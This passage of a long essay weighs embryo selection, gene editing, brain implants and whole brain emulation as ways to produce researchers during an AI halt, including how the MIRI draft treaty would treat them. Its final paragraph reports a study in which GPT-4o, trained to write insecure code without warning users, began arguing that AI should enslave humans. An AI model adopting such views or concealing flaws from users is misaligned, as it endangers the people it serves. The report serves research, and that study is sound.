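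The newest published predictor has nearly reached that ceiling. Its developers trained it mostly on UK Biobank, a research collection of British volunteers' DNA and health records, and set aside the siblings in the collection for testing. The score had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on a short reasoning test in the population and 0.36 among 4,642 pairs of siblings, so it keeps most of its accuracy within families. The test has only thirteen questions and measures ability roughly. When the developers corrected for this and added a smaller American sample, they estimated a correlation of 0.45 with general ability. The formula gives 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos without the correction and 7.3 with it. The corrected figure is above the sceptics' ceiling, but the studies behind that ceiling probably relied on imperfect tests too.

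Outsiders cannot check the reported accuracy, because the score is part of a commercial product and the developers have kept secret how they built it. One of the journal's reviewers wanted to reject the paper for that reason. The developers repeated their tests with a score built from published data, though, and reached similar conclusions about families. The new score works less well outside the European population it was trained on, keeping about two thirds of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

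Shulman and Bostrom were thus too optimistic about the scores, at least for now, while the three-point gain that Karavani and colleagues found is out of date. The difference matters to parents, but it has little effect on how soon there could be people with an IQ of 205. The gain is proportional to a score's accuracy, which is the square root of the variance the score explains, so doubling the explained variance would increase the gain by only 41%.

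### Repeating the selection

Animal breeders get large changes by selecting and breeding from the best animals over successive generations. Humans take too long to grow up for this, and few people would want to take part, but in principle a laboratory could do it with cells. It would choose the highest-scoring embryos, extract stem cells from them, turn those into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the process, and nobody would be born until the last round. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the idea in its present form in 2009.

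Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each round of selection would take six months or less. At 6.5 points a round, sixteen rounds would add 104 points in about eight years. At their more generous 11.5 points, nine rounds would add about as much in under five years. Both sums use the same gain for every round, but selection uses up variation, so later rounds would gain less unless the laboratory started with many donors. It would need many donors anyway to avoid inbreeding. The resulting children would be only distantly related to any one donor, which would put off most couples who want a child of their own.

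Benson-Tilsen prefers a variant without embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles the chromosomes each time. If researchers could trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could select the cells with the best scores and repeat the process. Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could raise a score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. The gain in IQ would be smaller because the score predicts IQ imperfectly. Benson-Tilsen assumes an accuracy of about one third, so ten standard deviations of score would add about 50 IQ points.

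This gain is very large, but less than half the target. The children's IQs would average 150 with a standard deviation of about 14, because the score misses most of what makes people's IQs differ. If the bell curve held, around one in 20,000 would reach 205, so producing a thousand such people would require twenty million births. With the newest predictor, which has an accuracy of 0.45, the same procedure would produce an average of 167. About one child in 400 would then reach 205, and a thousand of them would require some 400,000 births. These figures don't account for how many would choose to work on alignment.

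A laboratory could push the scores further and aim for an average of 205, and with thousands of variants available, it would not soon run out. But the scores might no longer predict intelligence at that level, because researchers calibrated them on ordinary people, and nobody has a genome like the ones this method would produce. Breeders have taken maize and chickens well beyond the range of the original stock, which is somewhat encouraging. However, modern meat chickens, bred for fast growth, are also prone to lame legs and failing hearts.

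The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from mouse eggs made this way more than a decade ago, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs another way, by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg and inducing it to discard half its chromosomes. Fewer than a tenth of the fertilised eggs developed far enough for a clinic to transfer them, and chromosomal errors were widespread. The technique also uses up a donated egg each time, so it is poorly suited to many rounds of selection.

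Benson-Tilsen thinks that a good enough list of genes already exists, and that the main bottleneck is the epigenetic problem of turning a cell with those genes into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that help control which genes an embryo switches on, and some marks differ depending on which parent the DNA came from. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have an excellent genome but the wrong marks, which could kill the embryo or make the child ill. Biologists do not fully understand what the right marks are or how to restore them.

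### Editing, copying and writing genomes

Gene editing looks more direct, since a tool such as CRISPR can change a variant in an embryo rather than leaving it to chance. But intelligence depends on a vast number of variants, each with a tiny effect. If 10,000 equally common variants of equal effect explained 35% of the variation in IQ, each copy of a favourable variant would be worth about an eighth of a point, and a gain of 105 points would take more than 800 correct edits. In reality, some variants have larger effects than others, so someone who knew which ones could achieve the same gain with fewer edits.

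That editor would also need better information than an embryo selector does. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but sit close to one that does. The two are usually inherited together, so a clinic choosing among whole embryos can use either. Editing only the variant with no effect would change the score but not the trait. Each cut also risks damaging DNA elsewhere. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, says that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight has a commercial interest in that answer, but Branwen reached much the same conclusion in an earlier review.

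Branwen also considered cloning, which requires no knowledge of genes. A clone of the most capable available donor might be three or four standard deviations above average, allowing for the part of the donor's ability that came from luck and upbringing. That is a larger gain than embryo selection can offer, but a clone could never exceed the donor, and researchers have done very little work on cloning humans. A laboratory could also, in theory, write a whole genome from scratch, using the best known version of every variant. In the late 2010s, Branwen estimated that this would cost up to a billion dollars and take more than fifteen years. A synthetic genome would have the same problem with epigenetic marks.

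### Methods for adults

A treatment for adults would avoid both the problem of consent and the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. It would need to add only three standard deviations, rather than seven, to bring someone with an IQ of 160 to the target. About one person in 30,000, or some 250,000 people worldwide, has an IQ at least that high, and some of them already work on alignment.

Benson-Tilsen thinks gene editing in the adult brain could raise intelligence by at most three standard deviations, and calls even that optimistic. An editor would have to get past the skull and the blood-brain barrier, reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells, and avoid damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing and are inactive by adulthood, so editing them in an adult would probably do little.

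Brain implants have made more visible progress, because companies such as Neuralink can test them on paralysed patients who need them. Present devices make fewer than 10,000 connections with the brain, while Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons cannot simply implant a hundred times as many. It is also not obvious what to connect them to, since nobody knows how to write a program that would help a brain think better about philosophy rather than just calculate faster. Benson-Tilsen therefore finds it more promising to link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and let the neurons learn to use the new connections. Two linked people might benefit from a hundredth as many connections, but it isn't clear that they would be much better at hard problems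 than two people talking.

Other proposals include transplanting neurons grown in a dish, or using signalling molecules to restore some of a child's capacity to learn in adults. Progress on all of them would be slow to measure. Researchers working on genetic methods can use existing data on the genes and abilities of millions of people, but those working on adult treatments have to start with volunteers, and each trial might take months or years to show an effect. IQ tests are a poor guide because people improve at them with practice, and animal experiments cannot show whether a treatment makes people better at mathematics. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects the adult route to need decades of research too, unless a government backed it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That research might take as long as the twenty years saved by not having to wait for children to grow up.

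### From a technique to a researcher

Embryo selection is available now. A child conceived in early 2027 would be born that year and turn 20 to 25 between 2047 and 2052, with an expected advantage of a few IQ points. The dates for repeated selection depend on when researchers can make safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Branwen's review put repeated selection more than ten years away and said it might not be feasible for decades. The fast case below assumes that developing a safe way to make these cells takes ten years from now, followed by a year of selection and a year for the pregnancies. The slow case assumes twenty years of development, then sixteen six-month rounds of selection.

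| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells | 2036 | 2046 |
| First strongly enhanced children born | 2038 | 2055 |
| Oldest of them begin research, aged 20 to 25 | 2058–2063 | 2075–2080 |

These dates are illustrations, and the missing step may take longer than either column allows. They also cover only the first few children. A cautious society would want to see how those children turned out before creating hundreds of thousands more, and waiting until they were ten would move the main group into the 2070s even in the fast case. Some might contribute sooner, since extremely able people often start early and some mathematicians have done important work before they were twenty. But it would be a mistake to count on that for alignment, which may need more than raw ability.

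The researchers would then still have to do the research, for which Yudkowsky and Soares allow years or decades. A halt that relied on this route would probably have to last until the 2060s at the earliest, and quite possibly until the end of the century.

More money could shorten some of these timelines, but very little is going to the hard parts of the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, planned to give between $2 million and $4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. The Reproductive Frontiers Summit, a conference on reproductive technology, was due to meet in Berkeley in June. Companies have more to spend. The American company Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Orchid screens embryos for conditions such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and Herasight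 also offers IQ predictions.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that demand for healthier children will pay for most of the technology, since the same laboratory methods can be used to raise intelligence. This is plausible for making eggs from stem cells, because infertile and same-sex couples badly want it. It is less convincing for the sixteen rounds of selection at the extreme end of the plan. Couples who want a healthy child of their own need only one round, perhaps from a large number of embryos, and have little reason to pay for more.

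### The objection that AI will arrive first

An obvious objection is that AI companies will not wait. A commenter on *New cause area* argued that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, so enhancement will have achieved nothing if AI that matches or exceeds people arrives within fifteen. The commenter would rather work directly on aligning AI, then use the aligned system to develop enhancement quickly and safely. This reverses the plan, so it does not answer those who think unenhanced humans cannot align AI.

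Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement would be almost useless if AI came that soon, but doesn't think anyone should be very confident that it will. *New cause area* argues that even on fairly aggressive forecasts, having the enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by something like a percentage point. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, which makes it more likely than not within fourteen years. The chance that it has still not arrived is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50, so being ready a decade sooner would make a difference in about 5% of cases. If the yearly chance is 10%, the difference falls to about one percentage point.

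The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the yearly chance of AI. At 20%, which makes AI more likely than not within about three years, the benefit is roughly a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the researchers solve the problem as soon as they are ready, and that nobody else would have solved it in the meantime. If they had an even chance of success, the benefit would be half as large. Someone who expects AI within a few years should therefore still see almost no value in enhancement without a halt, despite Benson-Tilsen's reply.

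With a halt, the same arithmetic is much more favourable. The yearly chance that matters is then the chance that the halt fails. If that is 2%, the halt has a 45% chance of lasting 40 years and a 36% chance of lasting 50, so finishing a decade earlier is worth about eight percentage points. This is why Benson-Tilsen, who puts a pause on AI first, also wants work on enhancement to begin at once. Enhancement needs a halt to have any time to work, and a halt that waits for enhancement loses something with every year that nobody starts. (Whatever else people lose by waiting four decades, including to the background hazard, comes on top.)

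### A technology with its own moratorium

Much of the technology this plan would need is already restricted. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had edited a gene to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in Nature for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, meaning changes that a person's descendants inherit. They suggested allowing no clinical use for an initial period of perhaps five years. A country could then permit a particular use only if it had given public notice, consulted other countries and established a broad consensus at home. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy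 organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

Many countries have gone further than a moratorium. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for trials of the procedure.

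Repeated selection might escape some of these rules because nobody rewrites DNA, but others would restrict it. British law allows fertility clinics to use only eggs from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. The United States denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos, and repeated selection would do both in large numbers. Ordinary embryo selection is legal in America, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready. Even for disease, the benefits look modest. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which studied breast cancer scores, choosing by score instead of by the embryo's appearance typically moved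 the choice by only 10 to 12 points in the ranking.

Public opinion is another obstacle. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that 45% of people support using such methods to prevent disease, but only 30% support using them to raise intelligence. The history of eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder, explains much of the resistance. One commenter on *New cause area* expects that people who had enhanced their children would come to look down on those who had not, and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replies that the technology should be cheap and open to everyone, and that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others. This reply is more persuasive for a gain of ten IQ points than for a gain of a hundred.

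The case for these restrictions on embryo editing resembles the case for halting AI. In both, nobody fully understands the system, a mistake may be irreversible, and the people who would bear the consequences have not agreed to them. Anyone who finds this argument persuasive about superintelligence should at least take it seriously when geneticists make it about embryos. But a failed edit harms a child and perhaps that child's descendants, while a failed superintelligence might kill everyone, so it is consistent to want a halt on AI and a looser rule for embryos. Doing so still means asking governments to relax a safety rule on embryos to provide a way of ending the halt on AI.

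How serious the conflict is depends on the kind of restraint. A ten-year moratorium that began in 2025 would end in 2035, a year before anything would be ready for use in humans even in the fast case above, so it would cause almost no delay as long as laboratory work could continue. A ban with no end date would be more serious, and so would a refusal to fund embryo research, because that slows the work that might show whether the method is safe.

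Some of the safety questions can only be answered by trying the methods on humans. Researchers can use mice and monkeys to check whether eggs made from stem cells produce healthy offspring, but not to learn what happens to a human mind when thousands of genetic variants all favour higher intelligence. Carmi Lab warned that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia. The developers of the newest predictor looked for such side effects in more than 5,000 American children. The results were mostly good, with higher scores linked to fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, fewer psychotic-like experiences, and no increase in autistic traits. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a stranger result, in which variants that seemed to raise carriers' IQ tended to go with lower IQ in children who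 did not inherit them. Statistical error may well explain this, but nobody has shown that it does.

All these studies are of people within the normal range. The first evidence about people far outside it would come from the enhanced children themselves, and some possible harms, such as mental illness that begins in early adulthood, would not appear until they were almost old enough to start work.

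## Emulated human brains as the builders

An emulation of an adult would not have to grow up first. If researchers could copy the brain of a forty-year-old mathematician into a computer, the copy would begin with everything the mathematician knew, whereas children produced by repeated selection could hardly start work before the late 2050s. Researchers could also run the copy faster than a living brain and make more copies. So far nobody has convincingly emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

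Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the plan its original form. It has three steps:

1. Scan a brain finely enough to record everything that matters to how it works. With present methods technicians must preserve the brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces, so the scan destroys it.
2. Turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron and finds its synapses, the junctions where it signals to other neurons. Modellers then need equations that predict how each neuron will respond.
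3. Run the model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. Engineers need a full record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, compares the process to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can write a program that imitates the old machine, and the old software will run on it without anyone reading the software's code.

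The case for emulated researchers depends on their really having human motives, and a convincing imitation of a kind person might have none. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it produces the same behaviour as the brain for the same internal reasons. The report's counterexample is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either remember the event or admit that it couldn't. The project described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) seems closer to imitation, since its scientists plan to train a model on five years of new brain data rather than copy one scanned brain.

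### From a fly to a person

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal whose brain anyone has mapped in full. In 2024 researchers published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of one female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male's brain and central nervous system, the largest such map so far. Another map, published in June, shows how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the fly. Earlier maps left this out, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

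Working brain models are well behind the maps of brain wiring. A group at Berkeley built a model from the 2024 fly wiring and fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons. The resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies feeding. But the group had silenced most of the model brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not sing, learn or fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly brain model that drives a virtual body, which the company calls a work in progress.

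The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex and includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has nearly as many neurons as a whole fly but covers only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

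In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates what the larger brains would require. The table combines his estimates with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and, for the fly's images, from The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). An exabyte is a billion gigabytes and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. GPUs are the chips that most AI systems run on.

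| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images of the whole brain | 21 million pictures | about 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Cost of a wiring diagram | a few hundred thousand dollars | a few hundred million for the first | about $100 billion for the first |
| Hardware for a simple model | a gaming computer | 20 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs |
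| First convincing emulation | 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | late 2040s |

The cost estimates depend on software soon doing nearly all the proofreading, which means correcting places where a program has split one neuron in two or joined two together. A person takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and can take more than 40 hours for a mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected proofreading to add $7 billion to $21 billion to the cost of a mouse connectome. Google has since released a tracing program, PATHFINDER, that reduces the human work by a factor of about eighty. If it did the same for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $90 million to $260 million.

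Cost estimates for the human brain vary widely. The $100 billion figure assumes today's equipment prices, and Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions by the time anyone builds it. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a scan would cost only about $4 billion with a technique that swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. That estimate assumes the best sample preparation and the fastest microscopes, which nobody has yet combined for this purpose, and it excludes the cost of learning how the neurons work.

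Schons warns that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to somewhere between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts such a simulation a few decades away. Past attempts give some reason to expect delays. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade, took over some of the goals of an earlier effort to simulate a rodent brain. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, several of those goals proved harder than expected. But fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation, so the field has never had the money or staff that a government waiting for it might provide.

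### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later they still can't emulate the animal, mainly because a map of connections doesn't show what each connection does. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, so they don't reveal which receptors it has or how strongly it excites or inhibits the next neuron.

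Neurons also signal outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small signalling proteins that can work this way. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took routes one would not have predicted from the anatomy.

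Modellers could correct for all this if they had recordings of every neuron. The most complete recording from an adult animal covers about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Their plan is to learn from worms, flies and young fish how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains that researchers can map but not fully record. Schons calls this approach speculative.

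Learning is even harder to emulate. As a brain works, its synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. Scientists understand the brain's fast signals well but these slower changes poorly, partly because the best microscopes destroy the tissue and so can't photograph the same synapse twice. Most existing models therefore leave the connections fixed. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, but it could not form new memories, so it couldn't spend a year working on alignment.

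Learning rules that were only slightly wrong might be worse than none, because the emulation would seem to work. Antidepressants, poor sleep and small genetic differences all change how people learn and feel. The essay suggests that an emulation with faulty learning rules could drift in a similar way, and might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". It estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and that a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the number of measurements needed.

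Researchers may also be unable to copy a trusted scientist at first. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. But a person's knowledge and character depend on that person's own wiring. A composite would have no education or record of good conduct, and somebody might have to raise it, so emulation would lose its main advantage over enhanced children.

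### Why emulations might be safer builders

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists three possible advantages of emulations over AI. People would better understand what emulations could do, emulations would inherit human motives, and they might arrive more gradually. The point about motives extends the "pre-aligned" argument for enhanced humans. That argument is stronger for emulations than for genetic methods, because a laboratory could choose to emulate an adult who has behaved decently for decades.

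The most obvious attraction of emulations is speed. Hanson imagines a typical emulation thinking a thousand times faster than a person, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that five times is nearer the limit on current hardware. A detailed model must update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next update. At five times human speed, each update and exchange must finish within 20 microseconds; at ten times, the limit falls to 10, and the calculation alone takes about 11. A fivefold gain would still be valuable during a halt, since it would fit thirty years of thinking into six.

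Emulation would also be expensive. The essay's author roughly estimates, with an AI model's help, that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. That is $350 million a year, or $35 billion a year for a team of a hundred. Even at top speed, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost about forty times as much as an hour from a well-paid living expert. The author concludes that emulations could never compete with AI, but that the best case for them is a world with a global moratorium, because nobody could then build a better AI instead. Even then, a government could hire two hundred well-paid living experts for the hourly cost of one emulation, so it would need a reason to think that one exceptional person working quickly was worth more.

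Tsvi Benson-Tilsen points out that engineers could inspect everything inside an emulation, repeat its thinking exactly and start a second copy from any moment. Such copies might help correct for scientists' attachment to their own theories. A laboratory could restore a copy of a researcher from before they had an idea and ask it to find the flaw in that idea. The copy would have the same ability and training as the researcher but no stake in the answer, and living scientists have no colleague like that to consult.

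But a copy would share the original's blind spots. If a researcher never thinks to doubt an assumption, a thousand copies probably won't either, and their agreement would look like much stronger evidence than it was. A serious programme would need copies of people who think differently, and each new person would require another scan. Emulation also doesn't make anyone smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present humans can recognise a sound solution to alignment, and faster copies of them might just reach the wrong answer sooner. Engineers could try to improve an emulated mind, but Benson-Tilsen notes that they would first have to work out what makes a brain smarter, whereas genetic methods can copy what nature already does.

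### Whether brain-inspired AI would come first

Bostrom's main worry in *Superintelligence* is a "technology coupling," in which developing one technology tends to bring about another. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, neuroscientists might discover some of the principles that make brains capable. An engineer could build those principles into an AI without copying the rest of the brain, including the parts responsible for human motives. The resulting "neuromorphic AI" could be powerful, poorly understood and indifferent to people, and Bostrom considers it probably more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Benson-Tilsen similarly fears partial success, and adds that such a system could keep growing because no skull would limit its size.

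Hanson thinks we will come to understand the brain much more slowly. In *The Age of Em*, brains are tangled because evolution didn't design them to be easy to understand, so engineers learn to run them long before they learn to redesign them. If he is right, full emulation could arrive long before brain-inspired AI.

The present state of the field counts against Hanson. Since nobody can record a whole human brain in action, researchers building emulations will have to work out general rules for how neurons respond and learn. The learning rules are also what AI designers would most like to borrow. But those rules may depend too much on the brain's chemistry to be of much use to them, and AI has advanced very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward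 by only about a day.

That estimate describes a world where AI companies are free to race ahead. Under a halt, their usual methods would be illegal, and an approach that needed little computing power would matter much more. The essay cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does. One H100 chip performs almost exactly that many. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, twenty years of experience would take 10^15 operations a second for about 630 million seconds, or 6 × 10^23 operations. This is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and the sixteen chips that an owner may keep unmonitored could perform them in about fifteen months. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and nobody has such an algorithm. But Scher and colleagues themselves point out that people learn from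 far less data than current AI does, which suggests that better algorithms exist.

Bostrom also objects that emulations would only postpone the dangerous step. Somebody would still have to build the superintelligence, so humanity would face the risks of both technologies in turn. If ordinary researchers would run a 10% chance of catastrophe when they built it, and developing emulations carried a 5% chance of its own, the emulated researchers would have to bring the later risk down to about 5.3% just to keep the total at 10%.

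### Editing, theft and power

An emulation could also lose the human motives that were supposed to make it safe. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is much more likely than with other kinds of enhancement, because engineers would copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. Those gaps may well be in the older structures deep in the brain, which have a lot to do with what people want. These structures vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately would take more research, and a laboratory might reproduce someone's reasoning before it could reproduce their conscience.

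Deliberate editing is a different danger. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that an owner could test many versions of an emulation, keep the most loyal and copy it in large numbers. The copies might cooperate far more closely than any group of humans and be willing to die for one another. A government or company with such a workforce would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials, a need that has limited rulers throughout history.

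Hanson expects something more like a market. In *The Age of Em*, most emulations descend from fewer than a thousand people, but they work for many competing owners, and edits to their minds stay small because nobody understands brains well enough to make larger ones. This scenario is reassuring about the risk of a single tyrant but less so about ordinary humans, who in Hanson's account are soon too slow to earn a living. It also fits a waiting period badly, because a halt would probably put the first emulations in one or two supervised government programmes, where competition could do little to restrain whoever was in charge.

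Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger depends largely on how fast and cheap computers are when the first emulation works. If they were already very fast and cheap, its owners could create an enormous population of emulations almost overnight. Slower computers would give society time to adjust, so Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner. A halt that stopped chips from improving while scanning continued would have a similar effect, although today's chips could already run a fair number of emulations. The essay on the AI transition cites a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else.

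Eckersley and Sandberg also put great weight on computer security. An emulation is a file, and a thief who copied it would have a skilled worker who could not leave or call for help. They argued that open research is safer if owners can protect their machines, because many groups would share the technology, but that it could make matters worse if computers are hopelessly insecure. They leaned tentatively towards openness. That is hard to combine with a halt, since people who wanted to build AI could also use any helpful discoveries about the brain that open research made public.

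### What the builders would be owed

A faithful emulation of a person might be able to suffer as that person could. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer can be conscious, and no experiment has settled the question. As a precaution, Sandberg proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that we assume an emulation could have every mental property of the original and treat it accordingly. This rule would already apply to an emulated mouse. Sandberg adds that researchers could give emulated animals perfect painkillers by blocking the relevant signals in the model.

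That would help much less with a human researcher, whose distress need not be physical. The early versions would be the worst off, because engineers would learn to make emulations by making bad ones. If a faulty emulation is a confused or terrified person, a laboratory might create hundreds of such people before it got one right. Attempts to run emulations on less computing power could add to the suffering. One method would train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that producing the training data could mean putting someone through years of experience.

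Consent is simpler than for enhanced children, at least at first. An adult could agree to the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. But the scan would kill the volunteer, so a laboratory might have to rely on people who were already dying. The copy might also change its mind once it experienced its new life. Hanson is fairly relaxed about copies that exist for a few hours to finish a task, and suggests they might see their end as more like forgetting an evening than dying. Some people would surely see it that way, but a programme could not assume that everyone it copied would keep doing so.

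The deeper problem is that many of the safeguards would be crimes if anyone used them on a person. Supervisors would read the emulation's thoughts, reset it when it misbehaved, test it in staged situations and keep it cut off from the world. If emulations have human rights, supervisors would have to give up most of these controls and trust them about as much as they would trust a living colleague. Supervisors who keep the controls may be enslaving the people whose good will they rely on.

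### What the MIRI draft would allow

A halt meant to allow time for brain emulation could easily prevent it. Emulating a brain requires AI to trace the neurons and large numbers of chips to run the emulation, and better chips than today's would help. The draft by Scher and colleagues affects each of these differently.

Image analysis should be fairly safe. The draft permits research on specific applications, including scientific discovery. A program that only traces neurons does not advance general intelligence, and its developers could train it without approval if they stayed under the lower threshold. Running it on a whole brain would take many chips, but inspectors could monitor the data centre as they would for any other permitted work.

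It is less clear that the draft would permit running the emulation. The draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and an emulated person would do all of these. It defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. Fitting a brain model to recorded activity plainly meets that definition, and an emulation that learned from experience might meet it all the time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a real-time emulation needs between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second. If all of these counted as training, the emulation would cross the prohibited limit after running for twelve to thirty-nine days.

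The inspectors' methods could be a problem for emulations even if the definitions were not. Training an AI requires fast connections between chips, while running a finished one mostly doesn't, so the draft lets the coalition's technical body limit those connections to prevent prohibited training. Emulations also need fast connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, and their model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, mainly because the chips spent so long waiting for one another. Limiting the connections would slow such a simulation further.

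The draft's limits on chip research would leave emulators with roughly today's hardware, and the Executive Council could also cap annual chip production. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses. A hundred emulations would need about two million H100s, or 5% of the forecast world stock, so the council could support a team of that size. But the price would probably not fall much during the halt.

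The most important provision is in the notes to the article on research, where Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that the coalition might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If the coalition banned this work, member states could no longer fund, teach or publish it. This is a sensible precaution given Bostrom's argument, but it means that emulation, though legal while far from working, could be banned once it began to succeed. An emulation programme could ask the technical body for an exemption, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption, and might do so if it feared that the other would control the first emulations.

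## Whether alignment science can mature during a halt

Enhanced children and emulated brains are probably decades away, but ordinary alignment researchers are already at work. A halt that waited for them to finish would require their field to keep advancing without stronger AI systems to study, and they disagree about whether that is possible. It is also unclear what a mature science of alignment would look like.

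A mature alignment science could be a theory that predicts how a system will behave before anyone builds it. Civil engineers can tell from drawings whether a bridge will carry its load. AI developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they have no such formula for honesty, so they train the model and test it, and the results sometimes surprise them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users, and the model also began to argue that AI should enslave humans. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still lists a tool that predicts a new model's likely failures from those of its predecessors as a future project.

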